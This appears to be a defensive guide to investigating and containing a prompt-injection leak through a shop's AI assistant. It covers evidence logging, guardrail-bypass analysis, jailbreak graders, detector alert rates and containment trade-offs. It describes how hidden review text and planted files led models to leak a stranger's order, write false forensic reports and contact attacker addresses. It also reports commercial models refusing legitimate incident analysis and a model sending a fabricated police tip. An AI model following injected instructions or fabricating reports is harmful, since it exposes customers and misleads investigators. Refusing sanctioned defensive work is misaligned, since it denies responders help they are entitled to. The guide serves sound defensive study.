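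Software should do this at the moment of capture. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), which concerns AI agents for authorised security testing, includes a short script that runs after every tool call, saves the command and its output, and hashes the output. The model has no part in this, so it cannot pass off an invented result as evidence. The printed script is weak for the shop's purposes because it does not hash the command and it leaves the hash in the same folder as the file, where anyone who altered the file could recompute the hash.

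A chain of hashes makes changes to a log harder to hide. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each log row stores a hash of the previous row's hash, the row's sequence number and its own contents. Changing row 500 therefore breaks the link to row 501. An administrator could still rewrite the whole log and compute a new chain, so operators can copy the latest hash to outside storage that does not permit changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if the operator runs an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits, others still have to trust the operator.

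Many storage services offer write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The shop can keep the originals there and work only on copies. Neither write-once storage nor a hash shows that the record was accurate to begin with, since a faulty log entry can be stored and hashed like any other.

The custody record lists who collected each item of evidence, from which system, by what method and when, and then every person who received a copy. Each recipient checks the hash and signs for the copy. Anything extracted later, such as a single suspicious line, needs an identifier that links it to the original file.

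### A completed record for the kettle case

The details below are invented. The sealed files are in the shop's write-once store, and the record refers to them by number.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trace and time | T-20931, 9 March, 14:02:11 to 14:02:19 UTC |
| Identity | Customer C-558, signed in with a password; order tool used the assistant's own account |
| User's message | A question about whether the kettle is noisy; no attachments, no earlier messages |
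| System prompt | Version 31 |
| Model and settings | Provider's dated model name and request number; temperature 0.7, no seed |
| Retrieved documents | Three reviews, full source in file E-1; "source 3" in the prompt is review R-8817, second version |
| Payload | [PAYLOAD REMOVED: one line of white text in review R-8817, file E-2] |
| Rendered prompt | File E-3, complete |
| Memory | Checked; none stored for this customer |
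| Tool calls | One order lookup for O-40172; succeeded; returned one order, belonging to customer C-203; no human approval required |
| Guardrails | Input filter version 12: customer's message scored 0.03 and passed; reviews not checked. Order permissions: allowed. Output filter version 9: no card number or abuse found, passed |
| Output | Raw output in file E-4; delivered output identical, shown in the web chat |
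| Custody | Duty analyst exported all files at 16:40 UTC and recorded their SHA-256 hashes; investigator received copies at 17:05 and confirmed the hashes |

An investigator can now clear the customer. Her message contained no instruction, the order number in the tool call also appears in the payload, and the order belongs to someone else. The record distinguishes fields that the analyst checked and found empty from fields that nobody collected. If "Memory" were left blank, an investigator couldn't tell whether an earlier session had contributed.

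The placeholder lets the team share the record. Staff who write to the affected customers need to know what leaked, but they don't need the hidden line. The few people who do need it can request file E-2, which the team should keep in an encrypted archive, as malware analysts do with their samples. Nobody should paste the payload into a ticket or a team chat, where an AI assistant might read it.

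### When the payload attacks the tool that examines it

An AI tool that summarises logs is another language model reading the attacker's text. If the shop connected such a tool to its order database, the hidden line could make it look up the same order. The shop would then have accidentally repeated the attack on live data.

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on AI-assisted forensics, where the evidence comes from the person under investigation. They built disk images, planted instructions in ordinary text files on them, and loaded the images into Autopsy, a program for examining disks. A small open model, gemma-4-12b, ran on the examiner's computer and could search and read the files through 18 read-only tools. The researchers reported one live run of each of three attacks.

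In the first, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that an automated classifier had classified them as triceratops. When asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model said no and cited the note. Its tools returned every file as text, so it could not look at the photographs.

For the second attack, the examiner also gave the model a tool for writing files. A planted note contained instructions to record that the disk was faulty and the data unreliable. The instructions did not include a location, so the model searched for a folder it could write to and put the false report there.

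The third needed network access. The note told the model to contact a web address before reporting its results, which in a real case could warn a suspect. The model considered that this might be an attack but contacted the address anyway. A defence that relies on the model recognising the attack would have failed here.

Single runs give no success rate, and in wider testing the attacks often failed because the model never opened the planted note. They also succeeded less often against larger models. The unopened notes should not reassure the shop much, however, because its analyst would be handing the hostile text directly to the model. Breitinger and colleagues cite some evidence against this concern, a study in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

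Cutting off the network would have stopped the third attack, and withholding the write tool would have stopped the second, but neither would have prevented the false answer about the photographs. Giving the model a tool for viewing images corrected that answer on gemma-4-12b, but not on the other model tried. According to its developers, one method for marking untrusted text cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but an attacker who knows the marking can imitate it.

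The safest arrangement for the shop is an analysis model with no network connection, write access or link to production. A person or a plain program then checks the model's conclusions against the original files. Much of the work in the kettle case needs no model, because a text search can find the order number in both the review and the tool call.

### When a model refuses to examine the evidence

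Some commercial models refuse requests that contain hostile material. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, met this problem in July 2026 after autonomous AI agents broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

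The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Using it on the company's own machines, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

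A shop dealing with one line of white text may not run into these refusals. Hugging Face was submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, which a filter is far more likely to flag than a request to look up an order. Jailbreaks that ask for weapons or malware are more likely to cause refusals. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material, and the team can check in advance by testing its chosen tool on some old payloads.

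Responders could also use a vetted-access programme. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable cyber models to approved users. A responder would have to apply before the incident, and the evidence would still go to an outside company.

An open-weight model solves the refusal problem but remains open to injection. Every attack that Breitinger and colleagues reported succeeded on an open model running locally. A model that readily accepts hostile text may also readily follow instructions in it, which is the reason for keeping it isolated. Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend an isolated environment, with rules agreed beforehand on which model to use and for what.

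### How much to keep, and for how long

Full logging helps the shop's responders, but it puts customers at risk because it gathers in one place the addresses, health problems and card numbers that people type into chat windows. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs among the places where private data can leak, and count insiders with log access as possible attackers. In the kettle case, the evidence record contains another copy of the stranger's address.

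Redaction reduces the danger but can remove the evidence. Masking order numbers would delete the link between the hidden line and the lookup. Masking addresses would make the leaked answer look harmless, and cleaning up unusual characters would erase an attack that depended on them.

When a prompt is too sensitive to store whole, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests storing either a redacted version or a hash with the time, user and model. A hash can confirm that a prompt found elsewhere is the same one, but it cannot reveal what an unknown prompt contained, and it will not match if the attacker changed even one character. Hashing also protects short values poorly. A six-digit order number has only a million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in seconds.

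Consistent substitution preserves more information. The software replaces each order number with its own code wherever the number appears, and keeps the key in a separate store. Investigators can then see that the number in the review matches the one in the lookup without learning what it is. The method works only on values the software recognises, so it will miss an address spelled out in an unusual way.

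Encryption lets the shop keep the exact text while limiting who can read it. *aiAuthZ* encrypts stored payloads and clears them when the retention period ends, but never deletes the rows that describe each decision. The hash chain remains valid afterwards because it covers digests of the content, not the encrypted text. The shop could still prove that a lookup happened and that a guardrail allowed it, though nobody could read the prompt again.

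The retention period has to be long enough for someone to notice the attack. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a team that discovers a prompt injection three weeks after it first succeeded. With only two weeks of logs, that team would have lost the records of the attack's first week. They recommend treating the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access controls and a time limit, and point out that a log is no use in an investigation if the company is not legally allowed to keep it.

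The shop could reasonably keep full encrypted traces for a month or two and the metadata for longer. When someone reports a leak, the team exempts the affected traces from deletion and lets the rest expire on schedule. The exemption should also have an end date, or the stranger's address will stay in the evidence store long after the case closes.

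## Deciding whether a guardrail was bypassed

The shop's responders now have a full record of one request and must use it to work out which guardrails the hidden line got past and how far the attack went. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests questions for investigators, including whether anyone got past a guardrail, whether the attacker altered any prompts, and whether the output contained sensitive information. If the answer to the first question is only yes, an engineer still won't know which guardrail to repair.

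### Five outcomes and the fields that prove them

An attack on an assistant with filters on both sides of the model can end in five ways.

| Outcome | Fields that prove it | What can mislead a responder |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocked the request | The filter's decision is "block" and the trace contains no model call | A filter in monitoring mode logs "block" but lets the request through |
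| The input filter missed the attack and the model refused | The filter's decision is "pass", the raw output contains nothing forbidden, and no unauthorised tool call succeeded | An answer may open with an apology and then comply |
| The model complied and the output filter stopped the answer | The raw output contains forbidden content and the delivered output does not | Part of the answer may have gone out before the filter acted |
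| The user received forbidden output | The delivered output | A screenshot can be edited or incomplete |
| The assistant carried out an unauthorised action | The tool call, its arguments and result, and the identity of the user | The model may have requested a call that the application rejected |

It is best to start with the effects in the record and work backwards. A model can look up another customer's order and then decline to discuss it, so a responder who starts with the refusal might close the case too early.

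1. Write down which rule the answer or action may have broken, in the version that applied that day.
2. For each tool call that succeeded, compare what it touched with what the signed-in user was entitled to see or do. A mismatch is an unauthorised action.
3. Read the delivered output for forbidden content.
4. If the delivered output is clean, read the raw output. Forbidden content there means that the output filter stopped it.
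5. If the raw output is clean too, check whether the model ran at all. If it ran, the model resisted the attack. If it didn't, look for the input filter's block.
6. Beside each guardrail on the path, write whether it stopped the attack, let it through or never examined it.

A model can resist an indirect injection without refusing. It may answer the user's question and ignore the hidden instruction, which counts as the same outcome as a refusal. If a step needs a field that is missing, the responder should enter "undetermined" rather than assume the milder result.

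In the kettle case, the order lookup succeeded. The order belonged to customer C-203, but C-558 was signed in, so the assistant carried out an unauthorised action. The delivered output contained C-203's name and address, so the user also received forbidden output. Both outcomes go in the record.

The hidden line in the review bypassed three guardrails. The system prompt limited the model to the signed-in customer's orders, but the model broke that limit. The order permissions allowed the lookup, and the output filter passed the answer. The input filter was not bypassed because it never examined the review, so retraining it to recognise hidden instructions would change nothing until the shop also ran it on reviews.

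### Hard cases

Models often comply in part. For example, an assistant might refuse to give out a stranger's address but then mention the town. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of software that grades model outputs, used human ratings on a five-level scale: refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The last three counted as harmful. The shop can use a simpler test because its rule concerns facts. If the town came from another customer's record, the assistant disclosed part of that record, even if it apologized.

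A model may also invent the information an attacker requests, such as another customer's address. If no lookup succeeded and the address appears nowhere in the rendered prompt, the model probably made it up, and the shop can search its order database to check whether it matches a real customer. A supposed copy of the system prompt is even easier to test, because the shop can compare it with the real one. If the output was invented, the attacker still bypassed the model's refusal, because the assistant should have declined, but the shop has leaked nobody's data and has nobody to notify of a leak.

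Some chat applications display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the output filter reads only finished answers, the customer may see an address before the filter acts, and the log will still show "block". The responder can't tell from the filter's verdict alone how much the customer saw, and so needs a record of what the server sent and when. Any text that left the server counts as delivered, even if the chat window then deleted it.

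A guardrail can be bypassed even when no single answer breaks a rule. A customer might ask whether a stranger's street begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, then keep narrowing it down. Each reply is a harmless-looking yes or no, but eventually she has the whole address. The responder should judge the conversation by what the customer knew at the end that she was not entitled to know, and date the bypass to the reply that took her past what she was entitled to know. Software does not always judge such conversations reliably. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns, the success rates from two recent grading models differed by about 30% on two of the models under attack.

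The record may also not show why the assistant acted. Suppose a review tells assistants to look up the shopper's latest order, and a shopper asks where her parcel is and then retrieves that review. The assistant looks up her order, but no field shows whether the review or her question caused the lookup. The responder can look for details that appear in only one of the two, as the order number did in the original kettle case.

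If nothing separates the two, the outcome depends on what the user was entitled to. This shopper asked for her own order, so the lookup was authorised. The review was still an attempted bypass, and the shop should remove it. Trials in the isolated test copy with and without the review can show whether it changes what the assistant does.

### How people judge outputs

To decide whether a guardrail was bypassed, a reviewer has to know what the policy forbids. A reviewer can't tell from "Protect personal data" whether revealing someone's town is a violation. A usable rule specifies the content it covers, the people it protects and any exceptions, and includes an example of an allowed answer and a forbidden one. It also needs a version number, so that reviewers can judge each answer by the rule in force when the model gave it.

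Reviewers then need instructions on how to read a response. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets strict instructions for labelling 600 attempts to get weapons or hacking help from commercial models. A response counted as a successful jailbreak only if it gave specific, actionable guidance towards the attacker's original goal. On technical requests, it also had to be detailed and consistent enough for an expert to assess. Reviewers judged the substance of the whole response and ignored surface features such as disclaimers, refusals and compliant-sounding openings.

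People still disagree when they apply such rules. Two reviewers independently labelled a fifth of the 600 attempts, and their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a case that might lead to a breach notification, the shop should have two people judge the output separately and settle any difference using the written rule.

Whether a response counts as a bypass depends on what the responder is measuring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions that would fail in practice as harmful if the response showed an intent to comply. That test suits a responder who wants to know whether the model's refusal held, but not one who wants to know whether the attacker gained anything. The StrongREJECT benchmark of 2024 grew out of the observation that many claimed jailbreaks gave attackers little of use. Its grader gives a refusal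 a score of zero and rates any other response on how specific and convincing it is.

### How far to trust a model grader

People cannot read every answer, so teams use judge models (also called model graders), which make mistakes that a person would not. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices without detection. The model instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, and a judge model counted this as a successful jailbreak, presumably because the topic matched.

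The choice of grader can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. Davis and colleagues ran five attacks and scored them by asking three small models the same yes-or-no question. For one attack, the reported success rate was 6% with a Qwen model as grader, 10% with a Ministral model and 88% with a Gemma model. The graders also guided the attacks as they ran, so each figure comes from a separate run and some of the gap may reflect real differences in the responses. Even so, the gap is too large to quote a success rate without naming the grader.

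Using the same underlying model removes some of this variation, but not all. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six grading methods on two sets of responses that people had labelled. Five of the methods used the same language model, and the sixth, from the HarmBench benchmark, used its own classifier. On the first set, of 400 responses, the best method was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly reported success on 5.8% of failed attacks. StrongREJECT's method agreed 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

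Accuracy can make a grader look better than it is when successful attacks are rare. People had labelled 73 of the 330 responses in the second set as successes, so a program that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. One method scored 85.5% on that set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong. Mu also points out that each set came from researchers who had proposed one of the six methods. JADES came first on both sets, including the one its own developers did not build, which is somewhat reassuring.

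*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, which did well in Mu's comparison, was right only 45% of the time on undisguised requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and at best 58% of the time on those to a larger Gemma model.

Much of the difference probably arises because people in that audit labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The near-chance figures therefore do not describe how these graders perform on ordinary traffic. They are more relevant to a responder who runs a grader on traces that a filter has already flagged, since the filter also removes the easy cases.

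Adding graders is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. On some types of request, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. Agreement between graders therefore does not justify closing a case, though disagreement is a useful reason to send the response to a person.

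The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders, which scored compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and counted an attempt as a success only when all three scores were high enough. The combination agreed with people on 89.0% of the 600 attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. But it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. Undercounting is a cautious choice for a public ranking, but for the shop, each missed jailbreak means closing a case that should have stayed open.

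Davis and colleagues accept the same trade-off in their own method. A model is given only the response and infers what request it would answer. Another model call compares this reconstructed request with similar decoys to judge which is closer to the attacker's actual request. If the reconstruction is closer in most of the comparisons, the attack counts as successful. This method almost eliminated false alarms on refusals and narrowed the spread between graders from 82 percentage points to 12 on the attack described above.

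The method was much weaker on responses that did give the attacker something, because many of them revealed too little to reconstruct the request. Simpler graders also had trouble with partial answers. With the plain yes-or-no question, the Qwen grader misjudged 79% of incomplete but harmful responses, and the Gemma grader 26%. Davis and colleagues advise against using their method alone to certify a model as safe.

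The shop can check for leaked orders with ordinary code, as it does in the test copy, so it needs a grader mainly for judging insults or dangerous advice. Before relying on a grader, the team should test it on a few hundred of the shop's past responses that people have labelled. The sample has to include responses the grader cleared as well as those it flagged, or the team won't learn how many bypasses the grader misses.

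### What an alert is worth

Someone usually has to notice an attack before anyone grades its output, and in the kettle case a customer noticed it. Many teams also run detectors that check prompts for signs of injection, but a detector may be less accurate on a company's own traffic than its vendor reports.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts and tested them in four settings. One setting used prompts from the same sources as the training data, and the other three used prompts from elsewhere. No detector was best in all four. With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless prompts, DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, caught 74% of attacks in the same-source setting but 34% in a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions from other sources.

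Another setting included harmless prompts with suspicious words, such as "ignore" or "system". A simple model based on word frequencies had the best overall score there. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, caught 0.3% of the attacks there, even with false alarms allowed on 5% of harmless prompts. It came close to the best detector, however, on a more conventional set of injections.

These settings are mixtures of public benchmarks, not live deployments, and 694 prompts is a small training set, so the exact rates will not carry over to the shop. But LLM Guard's uneven results suggest that the problem extends beyond the researchers' own models, so the shop should measure any detector on its own customers' messages and reviews.

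Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks finds 95 of them. If it flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, it adds about 5,000 false alarms. The team has about 5,095 alerts to review. Under 2% of them are real, and the detector has missed five attacks.

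| Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |
| 34% | 1% | 34 | About 10,000 | 0.3% |

The last row applies DeBERTa's result on unfamiliar prompts to the same traffic. Reviewing the first row's alerts at five minutes each would take one person about 425 hours. Blocking every flagged request instead would stop 95 attacks but also turn away 5,000 ordinary customers.

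A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second detector with the same error rates but independent errors would keep about 90 real alerts and 25 false ones from the 5,095. Two detectors that both react to the word "ignore" would do far worse. It is better to check other evidence, for example by searching for traces in which the assistant opened an order that did not belong to the signed-in customer. That search would have found the kettle attack without using the prompt.

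An alert is therefore a reason to open the record. Even a confirmed alert shows only that someone sent an attack, so the responder still has to follow the steps above to find out what the attack did.

### The link that skews a summary

Microsoft's playbook on prompt abuse, published in March 2026, describes an indirect injection that leaks no data. A finance analyst receives an email with a link to a trusted news site. The link ends in a fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign, which the browser never sends to the site. In the fragment, an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarise the article in very negative terms. The analyst opens the page and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise it. The tool copies the whole address into its prompt, and the fragment influences the summary.

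The playbook responds in five steps:

1. Find out which AI tools staff are using and which of them handle sensitive files.
2. Monitor prompts, and use tools that strip out hidden fragments.
3. Restrict which tools can reach internal documents.
4. Investigate by matching the AI tool's activity with web addresses and file access, then block the tool or change its permissions.
5. Keep a list of approved tools, continue monitoring, and train staff to question what the tools produce.

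Microsoft assigns its own products to each step, so a company with other software would have to find equivalents.

The rendered prompt is the decisive field because it contains the link's fragment. The news site's logs don't include the fragment because it never reached the site. If the company has no records from an unapproved tool, its best evidence is the original email, which still contains the full link. The email would prove that an attack was attempted, but not what effect it had.

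The tool called no functions, so a successful attack could only have produced forbidden output. To judge whether the summary was forbidden, the company needs a rule, such as a requirement that summaries reflect their source fairly. A reviewer can then compare the summary with the article. If the article was itself scathing, a scathing summary might be accurate, and the reviewer faces the same difficulty as with the shopper who asked about her parcel. A responder who confirms that the summary is skewed should also record that no guardrail examined the address, since the tool did not clean it before building the prompt.

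### Whether a harmless bypass is an incident

Microsoft calls this scenario an incident even though the attacker obtained no data and damaged no system. The Coalition for Secure AI also counts jailbreaks and injections as incidents. It defines them by whether they bypass safeguards or alter the system's behaviour, and doesn't require harm.

Three reasons support this approach. Harm from a skewed summary may never be discovered, because an analyst who makes a poor decision is unlikely to trace it to a web address. The same weakness can become dangerous when a company gives its assistant a new tool. Declaring an incident also gets someone to preserve the logs before they expire and requires an engineer to fix the fault.

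The main argument for requiring harm before declaring an incident is workload. A declaration can bring in managers and lawyers and start formal reporting, which is a lot of effort for something as harmless as a poem about tea. Bored customers will persuade an assistant to do silly things every day. If each one counts as an incident, managers can no longer tell from the total whether anything serious is happening, and staff may stop reporting the trivial ones. In its triage advice, the coalition itself tells responders to check whether odd behaviour amounts to a security incident and to set priorities by impact, which is compatible with requiring harm.

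Requiring actual harm before declaring an incident is too strict, however, because harm often depends on luck. The shop could log every bypass with the name of the guardrail that failed, and declare an incident whenever that guardrail was protecting something important. The tea poem would be logged but not declared an incident. Suppose the hidden line in the kettle review had named an order that did not exist. The assistant would have searched for a stranger's order, found nothing and harmed nobody. The shop should still declare an incident, because the order number in the next review might be real.

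## Disabling the endpoint or narrowing what it can do

The shop's responders know that the hidden line got past the system prompt, the order permissions and the output filter. While they worked that out, the assistant kept answering product questions, and any answer could have contained another stranger's address. Someone has to decide how much of the service to switch off before the investigation is complete, without knowing how far the attack has spread.

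### Shutting down first or containing by degrees

The argument for shutting down first is that nobody knows the extent of a bypass in the first hour. The shop has found one poisoned review, but the attacker may have planted lines in fifty others, or written one for the refund tool. If the team turns off only order lookup, it is assuming that it has found every route. The shop can reopen an endpoint in minutes, but it can't undo the leak of an address. Damage can also build up quickly. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier can lead to thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

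The argument for containing an attack by degrees is that an outage also harms people. A shopper may miss a refund deadline, and the harm may be greater for a patient who relies on a pharmacy's assistant. Other software may also depend on the model. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, tells teams in its chapter on supply-chain attacks to check whether a model's outputs feed critical business processes before they take it offline. If the shop shuts down its assistant after every bypass, anyone with a working jailbreak can also cause an outage at will.

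During an attack, a team can only use the controls it has already built. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises drawing up a containment decision tree in advance that covers what the team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. If a shop has never separated its assistant's order tool from the rest of the assistant, it will have to shut everything down.

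### The steps from least to most disruptive

The order below is approximate. If a shop's customers mostly ask about parcels, for example, disabling order lookup may disrupt service more than requiring approval for refunds.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the session or account | A user who is attacking directly | New accounts, and injected text in documents |
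| Add a filter | Text that the filter recognises | Rewordings, and inputs the filter never examines |
| Limit the rate | Rapid trial and error, and bulk theft | Slow attacks, and those that work first time |
| Quarantine the poisoned source | New retrievals of that document | Other poisoned documents, and text already in open sessions |
| Revoke one tool or credential | Actions that depend on it | Harmful answers, and other tools that reach the same data |
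| Require human approval | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Hasty approvals, and harmful answers that involve no action |
| Switch to a fallback | Attacks on the part it replaces | Any weakness the fallback shares with that part |
| Disable the endpoint | All new requests to it | Other endpoints, jobs already running, and data already leaked |

Software can suspend a direct attacker's access automatically. OWASP's example is a rule that quarantines an API key after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in ten minutes. In the kettle case, the account to suspend is the one that posted the review. Suspending it would prevent further posts but would not remove the review.

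Rate limits work best against attacks that need many tries. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, a limit of five tries an hour gives the attacker about a 5% chance of succeeding in that hour, compared with about 60% for 90 tries. The limit doesn't stop the attack in the kettle review, because each shopper asks only once. OWASP recommends basing limits on token count and query type as well as frequency.

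After the team excludes the review from the search, its hidden line may still go back to the model with every new message in conversations that have already retrieved it. The team has to save a copy, then close those sessions or strip the review from them.

To withdraw a tool, an engineer should block it in the application or revoke its credential, though revoking a credential also breaks any other program that shares it. Deleting the tool's description from the prompt is weaker, because the model may still write a correctly formatted call and the application may still run it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop discussed how isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because an agent can reach many tools and services. They wanted more work on revoking credentials and on containment based on what an agent has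 permission to do.

Human approval suits rare, costly actions such as refunds, but it is impractical for frequent ones such as order lookups. If the assistant makes 1,000 lookups an hour and each takes 20 seconds to review, the shop needs six people reviewing constantly. The reviewer must also see who is asking and whose order it is, because an order number alone doesn't show that a customer is asking about someone else's.

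A fallback could be a page of standard answers, a queue for human staff, or an earlier version of the model. Rolling back the model would not help the shop much, because the order tool's permissions would still allow the lookup. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests lowering the temperature as short-term containment for simple chatbots. This could backfire if the model's most likely response is to obey the attacker, because less randomness makes that response even more likely.

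Disabling a shop's web chat may leave the same assistant running in the shop's mobile app or answering email. Engineers need a list of every endpoint and scheduled job that uses the model. If they want a complete stop, they should also revoke the credentials those endpoints and jobs use.

### Why a filter on the attacker's wording catches so little

The quickest filter to write blocks the exact line found in the review. Suppose eight words in that line each have two usable synonyms. The attacker can write 3⁸, or 6,561, versions with the same meaning, and the filter blocks one. If the shop adds one synonym for each word, the filter blocks 2⁸, or 256, versions, still less than 4% of the total.

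An attacker can also reword or disguise an instruction without changing its meaning. OWASP describes attackers who split an instruction across several inputs, hide it in an encoding such as base64, or switch languages mid-prompt. Decoding text and removing invisible characters before matching it against known attacks defeats some of these tricks, but not a new paraphrase. A classifier based on meaning catches more variants, but it also blocks more legitimate text.

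The simple filter is still worth adding because attackers reuse their work, and the same line may be in twenty other reviews. But the shop would get wider protection from a rule that blocks any answer containing details from anyone's order but the signed-in customer's, however the attacker phrased the instruction. The rule would miss an address that the model had written in an unusual form.

### What an hour of each choice costs

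Suppose the shop finds three leaks in its traces from the past hour and estimates that each costs $4,000 in legal work, notification and compensation. At that rate, leaving the assistant alone costs $12,000 an hour. Closing the endpoint costs $5,000 an hour in lost sales and extra telephone staff. Turning off order lookup while the assistant keeps answering product questions costs $1,200 an hour, and is the best choice if it stops every leak.

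Three leaks in one hour are little evidence about the true rate. If leaks happen independently at a steady average rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 an hour. Doing nothing could therefore cost from $2,500 to $35,000 an hour. Turning off lookup costs less than even the low end of that range, so the team can act before it knows the rate.

The rate matters more if the shop's only evidence is one complaint in 24 hours. If customers report every leak, the leaks cost $4,000 a day, or about $167 an hour, and turning off lookup costs more than it saves. If they report only one leak in fifty, the leaks cost about $8,300 an hour, and even closing the endpoint is better than doing nothing. Turning off lookup breaks even at 0.3 leaks an hour, or 7.2 a day, so it is worth doing if customers report fewer than about one leak in seven. That seems likely when victims rarely find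 out that someone else has seen their address.

The team may also be wrong about how the addresses are leaking. Perhaps the refund tool returns them too, so turning off lookup stops only half the leaks.

| True leak rate | Leave everything on | Lookup off, every leak stopped | Lookup off, half the leaks stopped | Endpoint off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 an hour | $400 | $1,200 | $1,400 | $5,000 |
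| 1 an hour | $4,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 | $5,000 |
| 3 an hour | $12,000 | $1,200 | $7,200 | $5,000 |
| 9 an hour | $36,000 | $1,200 | $19,200 | $5,000 |

At three leaks an hour, turning off lookup is cheaper than closing the endpoint only if it stops at least 68% of the leaks. A team that doubts it will stop that many can close the endpoint for half an hour while it searches the traces for other routes. This costs $2,500, compared with $600 for turning off only lookup, so the precaution adds at most $1,900. If lookup accounts for half the leaks, the shutdown saves $1,100 compared with turning off only lookup.

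The figure of $4,000 a leak is also an average, and some leaks do far more harm, such as one that gives an address to a violent former partner. The shop could reasonably decide to turn off lookup whenever addresses are still leaking, even when the arithmetic favours leaving it on.

### Scoring severity

OWASP's method for rating severity is quicker than a cost estimate, so it suits a team that has to set priorities in minutes. Responders score each of five impact categories, labelled A to E, from 1 to 4 if it applies, and the highest score becomes the incident's severity. *GenAI Incident Severity Matrix*, an article on the same method, lists the categories as AI functionality, data integrity, operational availability, reputation and remediation, and the four levels as low, medium, high and critical.

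For the kettle leak, the shop might give functionality 2, data 4, availability 1, reputation 2 and remediation 1. OWASP's rule uses the highest score, so the leak is critical, although the average of 2 would make it medium. Using the highest score prevents four minor effects from lowering the rating of a serious one, but it also means that one score set too high out of caution can trigger a full emergency response.

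The data score should be 4 here even if only one address leaked, because the order tool's account could read every order in the shop. In a Cloud Security Alliance article, Meghnagi and colleagues recommend severity criteria that cover both what the model reached and what it could have reached.

OWASP's suggested example deadlines for a critical incident are to start containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours, restore the service within eight, and tell executives immediately. At three leaks an hour, the first 15 minutes cost the shop $3,000 on average, and late detection can cost far more. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia, which went unnoticed for 72 days.

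OWASP gives taking a system offline as an example of containment for high-severity incidents, and recommends less disruptive steps for less severe ones. The shop should not choose a step from the severity score alone, because the score measures how bad the incident is, and therefore how fast people must move, but does not show which step would stop the harm. For example, switching off one tool may be enough to stop a critical leak through it.

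### Who does what, and who may switch it off

The Coalition for Secure AI includes a sample playbook for prompt injection, written in a format that security software can run. The software scans user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's own configuration for known attack templates. It then takes one of three routes:

1. If the injection came from the user, it suspends the session and asks a person to review the conversation.
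2. If it came from retrieved content, it checks the documents more strictly, ranks them again or removes the text.
3. If it came from the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline.

All three routes end with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident log.

The playbook matches the response to the attack's route, so in the kettle case it would remove the review and leave the customer's session alone. But it has no step for checking whether the injection worked, so it treats a review that made the model leak fifty addresses the same as one that had no effect. None of its responses turns off a tool, and it stops at the first check if the attack matches no known template. The shop would need to add a branch that is triggered by an unauthorised tool call and turns that tool off.

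The coalition also gives an example of how to divide authority. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does the work. Legal and compliance staff advise, and the communications team is kept informed. OWASP instead has a model governance lead decide whether to use a rollback or a "kill switch". A company that adopted both documents could end up with two people in charge of the same decision, or with each waiting for the other to act.

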